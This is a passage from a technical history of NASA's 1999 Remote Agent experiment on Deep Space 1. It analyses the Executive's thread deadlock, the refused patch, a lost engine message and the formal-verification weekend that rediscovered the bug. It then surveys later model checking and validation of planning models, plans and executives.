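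### Whose threads they were

Bernard et al. and Nayak et al. write that both deadlocked threads belonged to the Executive. But Havelund et al. at one point mention a "handshaking" communication between a Planner process and an Executive process, which, if correct, would make the Planner part of the deadlock.

The deadlock was probably between two Executive threads. Havelund and colleagues mention the handshake only as something they had heard before they saw any code, when they had no contact with the team that found the bug. Once they had the code, they described a loop that calls the event counters of ESL, the Executive's own language. The accounts that name two Executive threads come from the people who debugged the software in May 1999. JPL's statement at the time also fits, since it describes the component that issues commands as stopped while other parts kept working.

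The handshake story may still be partly true. The Executive ran one timeline for dealing with the Planner, which included the token "request and get next plan". Someone speaking loosely could have called the Executive's thread for that timeline the Planner process. Either way, the Planner's search and its plans did not contribute to the failure.

### Wednesday: a patch that stayed on the ground

The team quickly wrote a patch. Overnight they also designed a new six-hour scenario to cover what Tuesday's failure had prevented: ion thrusting, three simulated faults, and making one plan while running another. They built the scenario and tested it with the patch on Papabed in about ten hours. Nayak, the deputy manager of Remote Agent's development at Ames, told JPL that without onboard planning a ground team would have needed days to make a new plan.

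On Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but rejected the patch because it had not been tested enough. Rayman wrote in his log that the bug would remain, and that a Friday run would depend on whether analysis showed an acceptable risk of encountering it again. Based on their experience with the ground testbeds, Nayak and colleagues judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. They also prepared and tested a procedure that would let them meet most of the remaining objectives even if it did.

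According to *Very Remote Debugging*, the team fixed the running code in space. The two project papers and Rayman's log, which are closer to the events, all contradict this.

There were good reasons to send the patch. The cause was clear, the fix was short and standard, and Friday was the last chance before the asteroid preparations. Another deadlock could have ended the experiment. The change board usually handled a known bug by choosing a scenario that avoided it, but no scenario could control the order in which the threads ran.

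The team's estimate of the risk was also weak, because it rested on the ground runs, which had failed to predict Tuesday. Suppose that one run was bound to fail out of the flight and the roughly 3,000 ground runs that Muscettola counted, and that all of them were alike. The chance that the failure would fall on the flight was then about 1 in 3,000. It is more likely that the threads' timing in space differed from most of the ground runs. The formal tests listed by Bernard and colleagues include only 32 runs on the testbeds with the real flight software. (The developers also used Papabed for work outside the formal tests.)

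The flight suggested a much higher risk. If deadlocks occurred at random, on average once every 20 hours, the chance of at least one in six hours would be about 26% (1 − e^(−6/20)). A single failure is too little data to estimate a rate reliably, so the real figure could have been far lower, or higher, but the evidence did not support calling the risk "very low".

The main argument against the patch was that a mistake in it could have had worse consequences than the known bug. If the bug struck again, the Executive would stop, the engine would stay as it was, and controllers would have the procedure and the off switch ready. They had just been through this without harm to the spacecraft. The patch would have changed code that every plan depended on, and a mistake in it could have had effects that nobody had rehearsed. One night of tests would have caught some mistakes. For example, if thread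 A had gone to sleep without ending its critical section, it would have blocked the other threads on the first attempt. But a fault that needed rare timing could easily have gone undetected, as the original bug had through two years of tests. Because another deadlock would put only the experiment at risk, refusing the patch was the more cautious choice, even if the chance of a deadlock was as high as one in four.

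The team tested the new scenario with the patch but flew it without the patch. The published accounts do not mention a rehearsal of the new scenario on the unpatched program. The team had already run that program many times, so this left a smaller gap in testing than flying an untested patch would have.

Nayak and colleagues find it remarkable that the project accepted a new scenario so readily, and they take this as another sign of trust. According to Rayman's log from the start of the week, a brief second run was already scheduled, which makes the decision a little less remarkable. The project agreed to change the contents of that run at two days' notice.

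### Friday: a message goes missing

The second run began on the morning of Friday 21 May and lasted about six hours. The deadlock did not recur.

Remote Agent handled the three simulated faults. An electronics unit stopped responding, and the software reset it to restore it. A sensor then gave a false reading, and Livingstone correctly identified the sensor as faulty, rather than the device it measured. It could do so because its model treated sensors as parts that can fail. For example, if a switch's position sensor reads "off" while the current sensor still shows power flowing through the switch, the simplest explanation is a broken position sensor.

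The last simulated fault was a thruster stuck in the "off" position. Livingstone's only evidence was the resulting error in the spacecraft's attitude. It could infer that one of a particular pair of thruster valves had stuck closed, but not which one. Switching to a control mode that relied on other thrusters would correct the problem in either case.

A real fault also occurred when a message reporting a change in the ion engine's state did not reach Remote Agent as the engine was due to start. The Executive normally waited for confirmation of one step before commanding the next. For instance, in the start-up procedure that Bernard and colleagues print, it changed the attitude system's control mode only after confirming the engine's thrust. Without the expected message, the Executive stopped the start-up sequence, which Nayak and colleagues consider the correct response.

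Telemetry again let the team immediately narrow the search to a message that the flight software had either not sent or not delivered. Bernard and colleagues place the loss somewhere between the flight software and the RAX manager. The team was still investigating the cause a week later and never found it.

Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's condition was now wrong. This could have been serious, because the software based its commands, its recoveries and any new plan on its estimate of the spacecraft's condition. On Friday the error did no harm, and the rest of the scenario ran to the end.

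The developers had known that Remote Agent could not cope with lost messages. The flight software could have repeated its sensor reports at regular intervals, so that a later report would have corrected a missing one, but the team had decided that this was beyond the scope of an experiment. Tuesday's deadlock had a similar cause. In both cases, one part of the system sent a notification only once and another part missed it.

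JPL's release of 7 June describes the simulated failures in detail and does not mention the missing message.

### What "100% of objectives" counted

The project had required formal validation objectives from each of its 12 new technologies. The team estimated that Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives by the time they stopped the first run, and it met the remaining 30% on Friday. Rayman reported the total of 100% on 23 May, and the later papers repeat it. Nayak and colleagues list these objectives:

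| Component | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make plans on board; reject unachievable goals of low priority; replan after a failure; make back-to-back plans; allow the ground to change the goals |
| Executive | Accept low-level commands; start planning on board; run plans from the Planner and from the ground; recognise a failed plan and respond; maintain required conditions when something fails |
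| Livingstone | Confirm that commands took effect; detect, locate and recover from failures with its model; accept corrections from the ground |

Neither project paper explains how the team worked out the percentages. If the 13 objectives counted equally, nine of them would make 69% and the other four 31%, which fits. But Bernard and colleagues list 12 objectives in one place, leaving out the back-to-back plans, and 11 in another, so the team may have calculated the percentages differently.

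Remote Agent had to show each ability only once to meet the objective for it. The camera fault on Monday showed that the Planner could replan, and Friday's scenario showed that it could make one plan while the Executive was running another. Tuesday's failure gave the team a real reason to use the low-level commands. It is less clear when the Executive ran a plan sent from the ground. The cancelled 12-hour run was supposed to show this, and neither paper describes such a plan in flight.

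No item in the table requires the software to keep working for any length of time. Bernard and colleagues name a broader aim, to show that Remote Agent could command a spacecraft by itself "for an extended period of time", but the list they derive from it sets no minimum duration. The two-day scenario was never completed. Remote Agent was in control for 35 hours over the two runs, but the Executive had stopped carrying out its plan by about the twentieth hour of the first run, so it ran plans for 26 hours at most.

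The claim of 100% is therefore true, but it does not measure reliability. Two unplanned software failures occurred in those 26 hours, one inside the Executive and one in the message path that served it. The Planner made every plan the Executive requested.

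## After the flight: the bug is found again in a weekend, and why it had been missed

On the morning of Friday 21 May 1999, the day of the second run, the Remote Agent team gave some colleagues in the Automated Software Engineering group at Ames access to the Executive's source code, without telling them where the bug was. Havelund, Lowry and Penix had done the 1997 study in that group. The group had heard on Tuesday that something had broken on the spacecraft and had offered to help. Havelund and colleagues write that the team answered with a challenge to see how long formal methods would take to find the bug.

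### Friday afternoon to Sunday morning

The group wanted to know whether its tools could have found the bug before the flight. To make the test credible, it worked as a "clean room", with no contact that week with the people who had debugged the spacecraft. Those people were due back from mission control on Monday, so the group gave itself the weekend. The short deadline also imitated an emergency in which a flight team needs help within days.

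The group started out knowing that the flight team had been able to identify the bug from spacecraft data, and that the bug had something to do with a handshake between a Planner process and an Executive process.

The members divided into readers and modellers. On Friday afternoon the readers began going through the code, looking for the error or at least suspicious parts. They extracted about 700 lines that were fairly self-contained and small enough for a model checker, though they were not sure the bug was in them. On Saturday afternoon they gave these lines to the modellers and explained how the code and its data were organised, but did not share their suspicions. The modellers spent most of their time understanding the code. By Sunday morning they had a small model of it in Java, and their tool reported the deadlock that had stopped the Executive five days earlier.

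Writing the Java model took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks for the 1997 model. But the 1997 model covered the lock table, the database and the daemon, while the Java model covered a single exchange between two threads.

### A Lisp bug in Java

The tool was Java PathFinder, which in 1999 translated programs written in a large subset of Java into PROMELA models that SPIN could search. The group had chosen Java because it was a modern language with threads built in, and because they considered Lisp's future at NASA questionable. The translator was 6,000 lines of Lisp and took eight months to write. The group also applied it to a 1,500-line game server, a file transfer protocol for satellites and a data transmission protocol for the space shuttle's ground control.

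Java PathFinder could not read Lisp, so the modellers had to rewrite the suspect code in Java by hand, which was the kind of work the group had built the tool to avoid.

Their model contained events and threads. An event had a counter and two operations. "Wait" put the calling thread to sleep, and "signal" raised the counter by one and woke every thread asleep on that event. The modellers marked both operations as synchronized in Java, so that only one thread at a time could be inside an event. Thread A ran the loop from the Executive.

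The thread compared the counts in its own code, outside the synchronized operations. A signal could therefore arrive after the comparison but before the wait, and SPIN found a run in which this happened.

By default, SPIN looks for deadlocks, which are states where no thread can take another step, so the modellers did not need to write a property to find this one. The default check was enough because the model contained only the two threads, and picking out that pair was already a large part of the diagnosis. On the spacecraft, the Executive was still accepting low-level commands while the two threads waited for each other, so a model of the whole Executive might never have stopped completely. The modellers would then have had to state a property about the two threads, for example that event 1 always happens again.

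### Counting to three, or not counting at all

The Executive's event counters rose without limit, but SPIN needs a finite model, so the modellers made them count modulo 3 (0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2).

This could have gone wrong in a different program. Suppose the 1997 daemon remembers a count of 2, and three events arrive while it is checking the lock table. The real count would be 5, and the daemon would check again. A modulo-3 counter would be back at 2, so the model's daemon would go to sleep. The model would then contain an error that the program does not have. It would also lack the real run, in which the daemon carries on, together with any error further along that run. (The one-byte counter of the 1997 model had the same weakness, but it took 256 events to show.)

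Counting modulo 3 was harmless for the flight code as long as the two threads took turns. Thread B signalled event 1 once and then had to wait for a reply, so the real count could be at most one ahead of the count that A remembered. But a person has to make this argument for the particular program. Havelund and colleagues call their modulo-3 counter an informal abstraction because they had not proved that it preserved the program's errors.

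They later tried a more rigorous method on the same code, with a tool that the group was developing. The method, predicate abstraction, relies on the fact that thread A never uses the counts as numbers. It needs to know only whether they are equal. The user tells the tool to delete the counts and to keep certain true-or-false facts about them. In this case the facts included:

- E: the count that the thread remembers equals the event's real count.
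- G: the count that the thread remembers is at least as large as the real count.

The tool then works out how each statement of the program changes these facts. To do so, it passes logical questions to a separate program, the Stanford Validity Checker. When a signal raises the real count by one, the answers are:

| Before the signal, the remembered count is | E after the signal |
|---|---|
| Equal to the real count (E true, G true) | False |
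| Behind the real count (E false, G false) | False |
| Ahead of the real count (E false, G true) | True or false |

In the last row, E becomes true only if the remembered count was ahead by exactly one. The two facts do not determine whether it was, so the abstract program allows both values of E, and the model checker tries both.

That rule is why the method preserves errors. If we record whether E and G are true at each step of any run of the Java program, the resulting list is a possible run of the abstract program, because the abstract program allows whatever really happened at each step. Whether a thread is asleep does not depend on the numbers, so if the real run ends with both threads asleep, the abstract run does too. A search of the abstract program that finds no deadlock therefore rules one out in the Java program.

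The abstract program may, however, have runs that the real one lacks. If the user had kept only E, the tool could not have distinguished "behind" from "ahead". After one signal had made the counts unequal, another could have made them equal again in the model, and the thread would have gone to sleep with two events waiting. This cannot happen with a real counter, and G rules it out in the model. A poor choice of facts therefore cannot hide an error, but it can produce false alarms that people have to sort out.

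However, the guarantee does not cover the translation from Lisp to Java, which people had done by hand. Nobody had proved that this translation kept the Lisp program's errors.

### What the weekend proved

The readers and the modellers were supposed to work independently, but members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, when SPIN had found the same gap in the daemon. Havelund and colleagues write that this greatly helped to narrow the search. By the time the model checker ran, several people already suspected that loop.

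The model checker was then used to check only whether these two threads could get stuck. The result was still valuable, because a programmer who suspects a race can argue for hours about whether the fatal order is possible, and SPIN's trace settles the matter by listing the steps. Havelund and colleagues describe the result similarly in the body of their paper, where they recommend a model checker for "focused queries". In the abstract, they go further and credit the verification effort with finding the error in a short time.

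Before the flight, the group could have known about the 1997 pattern, but only the flight revealed that the code contained a bug and that the bug concerned two processes exchanging signals. Without that hint, the readers would have had to consider every part of the Executive that might go wrong, with no reason to concentrate on handshakes and no way of knowing when they had finished. A stricter trial would have included some fault-free code, to see how often the group raised a false suspicion.

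The readers needed only about a day and had none of the spacecraft's data. The weekend is therefore good evidence for the quick precaution of having someone who knows the 1997 errors read all new code that uses threads. It is weaker evidence that a model checker would have found the bug by itself, because SPIN never searched the rest of the Executive, or even all of the 700 lines.

### Three thousand runs without a deadlock

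In JPL's release of 7 June, Muscettola cited the bug's sudden appearance as an example of why the team tested the software in space as well as on the ground. The ground tests had been extensive, but they could not have shown that a fault like this was rare enough to ignore.

The calculation below treats the 3,000 ground runs as independent trials, each with the same probability p of a deadlock. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no deadlock at all satisfies:

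(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The tests show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one run in 1,000 would deadlock. If half of the runs were planning cases in which the Executive ran no plan, the limit doubles to one in 500.

Many of those runs were short or simulated, so hours on realistic equipment may be a better measure. The team ran more than 300 hours of system-level tests on JPL's flight system testbed without a deadlock. If deadlocks occur at random at a constant rate, then by the same reasoning the rate could still have been as high as one per 100 hours. At that rate, 38% of two-day runs would deadlock (1 − e^(−0.48)). To show with the same confidence that a two-day run had less than a 1% chance of deadlock, the team would have needed about 14,400 hours (600 days) of testing without one.

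Both calculations overstate the tests' chance of finding the bug because they assume that runs are independent. Repeated runs of one scenario on one machine tend to have similar timing. The deadlock required the scheduler to interrupt thread A in the short gap between its comparison and its sleep. If the scheduler switched threads at random times, averaging 20 switches a second, and the gap lasted ten microseconds (both figures are invented), a switch would land in the gap about once in 5,000 exchanges. But switches follow a clock, as do many of the threads' own actions, so a switch might always miss the gap on one machine and regularly hit it on a slightly different one.

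The team had good reasons to expect such differences. Its PowerPC testbeds ran seven times as fast as the flight processor. The team had also rebuilt the thread scheduler, so any runs made with the old one covered a different set of thread interleavings. Nayak and colleagues report that low-level Lisp problems kept appearing as the software moved from one testbed to the next. Most of the late ones came from adapting Lisp to VxWorks, the flight computer's operating system, where some functions that Lisp relied on were missing and others behaved differently.

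Havelund and colleagues attribute the flight deadlock to this effect of the environment on scheduling. That is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure how timing differed between the spacecraft and the ground, so the deadlock may instead have appeared in flight by chance.

A test could have forced the order of events that caused the deadlock by pausing thread A just after its comparison, but someone would have had to suspect the gap there before writing such a test.

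### Code that did not exist in 1997

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 check did not extend to the rest of the Executive. The first is that the study was meant to evaluate the technology, not to validate Remote Agent, and the group had neither the mandate nor the resources for a full check. The second is that the Remote Agent developers wrote the faulty code after the study had ended.

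The bug was missed more because of when the code was written than because of the mandate. The loop had not yet been written in the spring of 1997, so the group would not have found it even by modelling every line of the Executive. Only a later check could have caught it, and repeating the check was laborious because the model was written by hand.

Sharing the study's result would have taken less effort than the study itself. The Executive's central developers knew about it. Keesing and Pell had suggested properties to check, and Erann Gat, the developer of ESL, had answered the error reports. The critical section that the group suggested for the daemon would have suited any loop of this form.

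The published papers do not explain why the earlier finding was not applied to the new loop. One likely reason is that an error report about a daemon leads people to repair only that daemon. For the report to help with later code, someone would have had to restate it as a rule, for example that no thread may compare a counter and then go to sleep outside a critical section. Someone would also have had to check new code against the rule. The formal tests of 1998 could not replace that check, because they examined the program's behaviour, and a loop that broke the rule behaved correctly in almost every run.

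### Garret's recollection

Gat, who later changed his name to Ron Garret, gave Bell a more personal explanation in 2022 in *LISP in Space*, an episode of the podcast *CoRecursive*. He said he had designed the Executive's language to make race conditions and deadlocks impossible, then hired a programmer to write some of the spacecraft code in it. The programmer could not get one particular behaviour from the language's own constructs, so he called a lower-level Lisp operation that had none of the language's protection. According to Garret, this caused the bug.

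Garret blames his own supervision, because he told the programmer what to build but did not make clear that the programmer had to stay within the language. He compares ESL to Rust, a newer programming language that separates safe code from unsafe code, and says ESL had the same division but did not make it explicit. He also describes a project of four teams from three institutions, with nobody really in charge of designing and integrating the whole system, so a lesson learned in one place could easily fail to reach the others.

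He had hinted at the same explanation ten years earlier. The abstract of a talk by Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, lists "the limitations of static code analysis" among its lessons. (Static analysis examines a program without running it.)

The code that Havelund and colleagues print gives his account some support. In Common Lisp, a programmer normally writes a single colon to use a name that a package makes public, while a double colon also reaches the package's private names. The faulty loop reads the event counter with ESL's prefix and a double colon, but the operations for waiting and signalling have no prefix. One would expect this if those operations were public parts of ESL and the counter was internal. The evidence is slight, because programmers sometimes write a double colon where a single one would do, and Havelund and colleagues altered the listing to protect confidentiality.

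Other parts of his recollection conflict with the record:

| Subject | Garret's recollection | Accounts from the time |
|---|---|---|
| Formal analysis | A proof that the language kept its safety guarantees | A search of a small model, which found five errors |
| End of the first run | The team sent an event that freed the stuck program, and the scenario continued | The team stopped the run on Tuesday and flew a new scenario on Friday |
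| Signal time to the spacecraft and back | An hour (45 minutes in the 2012 abstract) | Less than a quarter of an hour |

The first conflict matters most because the five errors were in the implementation of ESL itself, and one of them was the daemon's lost wake-up. If a proof existed, it must have come after the repairs, and none appears in the papers. Garret may be remembering the SPIN study, in which the group searched each model exhaustively.

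The story that the program was freed is technically possible, since one signal for event 1 would have woken thread A. But by then the plan was hours behind schedule, and JPL and the project papers agree that the team ended the run. Garret could not recall the name of his own language in the interview, and his *Lisping at JPL Revisited* (2023) describes his 2002 essay about those years as "half-baked".

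Still, a supervisor is more likely to remember who wrote the faulty code, and what he failed to tell that person, than a signal delay. He also takes the blame, which makes his account more credible, although it clears his language of fault. The project papers report only a missing critical section, which is consistent with a low-level call made without one. His account is plausible on this point, but nobody else has confirmed it.

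It also omits that the daemon, which was part of ESL, had the same gap. The people who built ESL had made the mistake before anyone bypassed the language.

### One routine for testing and waiting

On Garret's account, the programmer either lacked a construct for what he needed or did not know of one. The loop needed an operation that compares the counts and goes to sleep in a single step. In outline, it looks like this:

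```
wait_for_change(remembered):     (no signal can interrupt this)
    while count = remembered:
        sleep, letting signals in only once asleep
    return count
```

Thread A would call this routine, store the number it returns, and signal event 2. Like the critical section suggested in 1997, the routine keeps thread B's signal from arriving between the comparison and the sleep. In the Java model, the same fix would move the comparison inside the event's synchronized "wait" operation, because Java would then keep other threads out of the event until the waiting thread falls asleep.

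The 1997 group could easily have verified such a routine by modelling its few lines with a handful of threads and checking that it never loses a signal. The result would have covered the daemon, the flight loop and any later code that called the routine, whereas a separate critical section in each loop depends on each programmer remembering to write it.

But the routine alone would not have prevented the flight bug. If the counter had stayed readable, a programmer in a hurry could still have written code that compared it directly and then put the task to sleep, and the programmer in Garret's story did something like that. The developers would also have had to hide the counter or look for code that read it directly. In the two listings printed by Havelund and colleagues, the 1997 daemon and the flight loop both read the counter through a function called "event-count". A text search for that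 name just before the flight would have found both.

The routine protects only against lost signals, so it would not have helped with the deadlock between pointing and turning that Pell and colleagues described in 1997, in which every signal arrives.

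## 1998 to 2026: formal checks of planning models, plans and executives

The weekend search covered one exchange between two threads of the Executive. Formal tools can also examine the rules from which a planner builds its plans, and the plans themselves. Researchers have worked on all three since 1998, and a success with one proves little about the others:

| Object of the check | Question | What a good result leaves open |
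|---|---|---|
| Domain model | Do the rules together allow anything unsafe, or rule out anything necessary? | Whether the rules match the real spacecraft, and whether the planner finds a plan in time |
| One finished plan | Does this plan obey the rules and reach its goals? | Whether the rules are right, and whether the executive can run the plan |
| Code | Can the program that makes or runs plans get stuck or do the wrong thing? | Whether the rules and goals it receives make sense |

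### Three model checkers and a robot

In 1998 Penix, Pecheur and Havelund tried model checking on the kind of domain model the Planner used. They worked with a small sample model of an autonomous robot, not the Deep Space 1 model. They translated it by hand for three model checkers (SPIN, Murphi and SMV) and left out all timing. Pecheur reports in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (2000) that the analysis found several flaws that testing had missed. He does not describe them, so it is hard to judge how serious they were.

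SMV finished in 0.05 seconds, while SPIN and Murphi each took about 30 seconds. SPIN and Murphi visit states one at a time, whereas SMV, a symbolic model checker, works on whole sets of states and stores each set as a logical condition. If a system has 50 on/off variables, the condition "the valve is closed" describes half of its million billion states. SMV uses a condition for the current states and another for the allowed steps to compute a condition for all the next states at once.

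SMV describes sets of states with logical conditions, which suits domain models because their rules allow the robot many next actions from most states, and SPIN has to list them all. The Planner's rules are also already logical statements, so they translate almost directly into SMV. The method can still fail because some sets of states have no short description, and in the worst case the conditions grow exponentially with the size of the system.

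### A rover, a rock and two clocks

Much of what the Planner's rules expressed was timing, so a check that ignored time could not reveal, for instance, a deadline that no plan could meet. In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund therefore moved to UPPAAL, a model checker that handles time. It works on timed automata, which are diagrams of states and the steps between them, with clocks attached. The clocks run continuously, and a step can depend on their values or reset them.

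The translation gives each timeline its own automaton and clock:

- Each procedure on the timeline becomes a node, and the rules about what follows what become arrows between nodes.
- The clock restarts whenever the timeline moves to a new node.
- A maximum duration limits how long the automaton may stay in a node, and a minimum duration sets the earliest time at which it may leave.
- A rule that connects two timelines becomes a signal, so that one automaton can take its step only together with the other.

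In the paper's example, a rover waits at its spacecraft for up to 10 time units, drives to a rock in 5 to 20, collects it in 3 to 9, and drives back. When collection ends, the rock's timeline must change from "at its location" to "with the rover". Khatib and colleagues used UPPAAL to check whether any run reaches the state "with the rover". It found one, and the steps it printed matched those of the plan that the Planner's search engine produced for that goal. The rock can be with the rover after 8 time units at the earliest (0 + 5 + 3) and 39 at the latest (10 + 20 + 9).

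A planning goal thus corresponds to a property, and a plan to the trace that a model checker prints. The model checker can search the rules for faults, such as a state that no run can reach or two activities that can overlap but should not. It can also help check the planner, because if one program finds a plan for a goal and the other finds none, at least one of them is wrong.

The example also shows how rules that look reasonable individually can fail together, although the paper does not use it to make that point. One rule lets the rover drive straight from one collection to the next. But the printed automaton for the rock has no arrow leading out of "with the rover", so a rover that begins a second collection spends its nine time units waiting for a signal that cannot come. The printed planner rules do not specify what may follow "with the rover", and the translation has made it a dead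 end. A user who found this in a trace would have to work out whether the fault lay in the rules or in the translation.

Khatib and colleagues report that their algorithm works well for models of limited size and complexity, but that complete planning models are much too complex to translate in full. The flown model had 18 timelines and 42 types of procedure. If each type belongs to one timeline, a rough count gives at most about 3 million combinations of positions (2¹² × 3⁶), and Pecheur wrote in 2000 that model checkers could handle several million states. But the parameters of tokens, such as the direction of a turn, can add far more combinations. One parameter with ten values on each timeline would multiply the count by 10¹⁸, even before the tool considered the 18 clocks.

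As a remedy, they proposed building smaller, representative models. This has the same problem as the 1997 study, in which a person decided what to leave out of the model and could leave out an error too.

### A model with 10⁵⁰ states

The model used by Livingstone, which diagnosed faults, was easier to check. It described valves, switches and sensors, and gave each quantity a few possible values, such as "off", "low", "nominal" and "high" for the flow through a valve. *From Livingstone to SMV*, by Pecheur and Simmons, presents a program of about 4,000 lines that translates such a model into SMV's language. The translation needs no further abstraction, because the engineers had already simplified the hardware when they wrote the model.

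Many of the errors the translator was meant to catch came from how engineers wrote these models. For each state of a component, the model lists the conditions for moving to another state, and exactly one of them must hold at each step. Suppose one entry moves a closed valve to "open" on the command "open", and another moves it to "stuck" when the pressure is high. If the command arrives at high pressure, the model is contradictory because it requires the valve to be in two states at once. If no condition holds, the model does not determine what happens next. An engineer could request checks for both errors in a single line, and the translator wrote the formulas.

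Pecheur and Simmons ran the translator on the Deep Space 1 models, which totalled several thousand lines. They found several minor bugs after the team had tested the models extensively. The translator's other main user was a group at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, which was modelling a plant to make rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere. That model had 10⁵⁰ states, compared with the 200,000 covered by the largest searches in the 1997 study, and SMV could process it in less than a minute.

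The number of states in these systems is a poor guide to how hard they are to check. Every state of the fuel plant could be reached within three steps, because almost any component could receive a command or fail at any moment, and few things had to happen in a fixed order. A symbolic model checker needs only a few rounds to cover such a space. Searching it for deadlocks is pointless, since a component can always take one more step by breaking. The Executive, by contrast, had far fewer states but long sequences of steps whose exact order mattered.

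Livingstone can misdiagnose a fault even when its model is sound. Pecheur and Simmons point out that their check cannot show that Livingstone will identify a situation correctly, but it can show that the sensors provide too little information to do so. The stuck thruster valve in the second flight run was such a case.

Pecheur argues for splitting the verification work. The reasoning program changes little from one mission to the next, so specialists can verify it once, perhaps with a theorem prover, and users can then trust it as programmers trust a compiler. The model is new each time, so its developers need an automatic way to check it. He adds that a correct program with a correct model can still fail, because the program's search may miss a plan that exists.

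### Faults that no plan would contain

A model checker can also report violations that no sound planner could produce, because it explores everything the rules allow, while a planner returns only sequences that reach a goal. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) calls these false positives. For example, a rover's rules might allow it to drive until its battery is flat. If every goal requires the rover to return and send its data, no plan contains that drive, and an engineer who changes the rule to prevent it may make the model worse.

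The proposed remedy is to tie the check to the goal, so that only violations on the way to that goal count. The result then holds only for the chosen goals. For a system like Remote Agent, which replanned after every failure, the starting state would matter as much as the goal, because a fault could leave the spacecraft in a condthat no earlier plan had passed through.

NASA researchers have also used SPIN to look for unsafe plans directly. *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* describes a method for showing that the possible plans have stated properties, instead of testing the planner on selected cases. Havelund, Groce and colleagues built a general tool to convert planning models for this kind of analysis, presented in *Automated testing of planning models*. They say the challenge is to improve test coverage enough to ensure that a planner cannot generate an unsafe plan.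 This is a stricter standard than the one Remote Agent's testers had tried to meet with a few hundred cases.

### Replaying a plan

Checking one finished plan avoids the problem of size, because there is only one sequence to follow. Many planning researchers write their models in a common language called PDDL, and *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* documents a program that validates one or more plans for a given model and problem. In outline, a validator replays the plan:

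1. Start from the initial state.
2. Take the next action in order of time and check that its conditions hold at that moment. If they do not, reject the plan.
3. Change the state as the model prescribes, and go back to step 2.
4. After the last action, check that the state satisfies the goals.

A validator, like Feather's database checker for Remote Agent, needs no search, but it accepts a wrong plan if the rule behind the plan is wrong.

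Replay also works only for plans in which every time is fixed. Remote Agent's plans left times open, and the Executive could not set all of them, because the length of the engine's warm-up depended on the engine. A check of such a plan must also guarantee that, however long the warm-up lasts, the Executive can set the times it controls so that every rule holds.

The difference appears with only three events. The warm-up starts at minute 0. The engine comes on between minutes 2 and 10, and the Executive learns when only as it happens. The Executive also has to switch the attitude system to another control mode. The table gives three possible rules for the switch, with invented numbers:

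| Rule for the switch | Range after propagation (minutes) | Can the Executive always obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 minutes after the engine comes on | 3 to 13 | Yes, by waiting for the engine and switching 2 minutes later |
| 1 to 9 minutes before the engine comes on | 0 to 9 | Yes, by switching at minute 1 |
| 1 to 3 minutes before the engine comes on | 0 to 9 | No |

Under the last rule, the switch must come by minute 1 if the engine comes on at minute 2, but no earlier than minute 7 if the engine comes on at minute 10. At minute 1, the Executive cannot know when the engine will come on. No fixed time would work under the top rule either, but the Executive can watch and react. Planning researchers call a plan dynamically controllable if there is a way to react that always succeeds using only what has already happened.

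Propagation leaves a non-empty range in all three rows, so the Planner's flight test would have accepted all three plans if the model had given the warm-up a range like any other duration. Allowing for the longest warm-up avoided this problem.

Cesta, Finzi and colleagues check flexible plans by translating them into timed game automata, in which the executive controls some steps and its surroundings control the rest. A plan passes if the executive has a winning strategy, one that obeys every rule whatever its surroundings do. They report that the approach is feasible, with acceptable computing times for analysis before the plan runs.

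Even a plan that passes formal checks depends on the executive to detect each event and respond in time. Remote Agent's Executive failed to do this on 18 May 1999.

### Proving that there is no plan

A validator can check a finished plan by replaying it, but it has nothing to replay when a planner reports that no plan exists. The user then has to trust that a complicated program searched everywhere, or investigate by hand, as Remote Agent's testers did.

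*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) presents a three-step method for certifying that a planning problem involving time has no solution. A program encodes the problem as a network of timed automata, a fast model checker searches the network, and a separate checker verifies the certificate that the model checker produces. The model checker can be as complex as it needs to be for speed, because the separate checker would reject a faulty certificate.

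The encoding is the weak point of any such scheme, as the rover's dead end shows. If the automata allow less than the planning problem does, the tool can wrongly report that a solvable problem has no solution. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore verified their implementation of the encoding in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The existing certificate checker had already been verified the same way. Khatib and colleagues had illustrated a similar translation with an example some 25 years earlier, whereas Wang and Abdulaziz proved theirs correct.

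Such a certificate could also answer safety questions. An engineer can set a forbidden situation, such as firing the engine while the camera takes a picture, as the problem's goal. If that problem has no solution, no plan from that starting state can contain the situation. Each proof would cover only one problem and would still depend on the rules people had written for the spacecraft.

### Checking the compiled program

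The Java PathFinder of 1999 translated programs for SPIN. Lowry describes a successor that instead has its own virtual machine, the program that runs compiled Java. Unlike an ordinary virtual machine, which follows one order of threads, this one can store the program's state, go back to it and try another order, so the compiled program itself serves as the model.

Storing whole program states takes a lot of memory, so the developers compressed them, which cut memory use about tenfold. They also treated two states as equal if they differed only in where the same objects lay in memory, which often cut the number of states tenfold. Lowry estimates that one person could analyse 30 lines of code a day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002. At the 2002 rate, a program as long as the part of the Executive examined in 1997 would take three days.

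An earlier version, which was still a translator, had passed a better blind trial than the one during the Remote Agent weekend. Honeywell had found an error, missed in testing, in how its aircraft operating system divided time between programs. The company asked the Ames group to look for the error without giving any specifics. The group found it, and Honeywell then set up its own model-checking team.

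The new tool could find errors in a program with infinitely many states but could not show that such a program was correct. By default it treated each line of Java as one uninterruptible step, though users could reduce the step to a single machine-level instruction. With the default setting, the search could miss a fault like the flight bug if it depended on an interruption between two operations on the same line.

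### Four teams and a rover's executive

Few people had run experiments to find out whether such tools beat ordinary testing. Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues did so at Ames with the plan executive of K9, an experimental rover, and reported the results in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*. K9's executive had a similar purpose to Remote Agent's Executive. Several threads carried out a plan, watched a database of conditions and responded when a step failed. The core of the program was 9,600 lines of C++, which the researchers translated by hand into 7,300 lines of Java.

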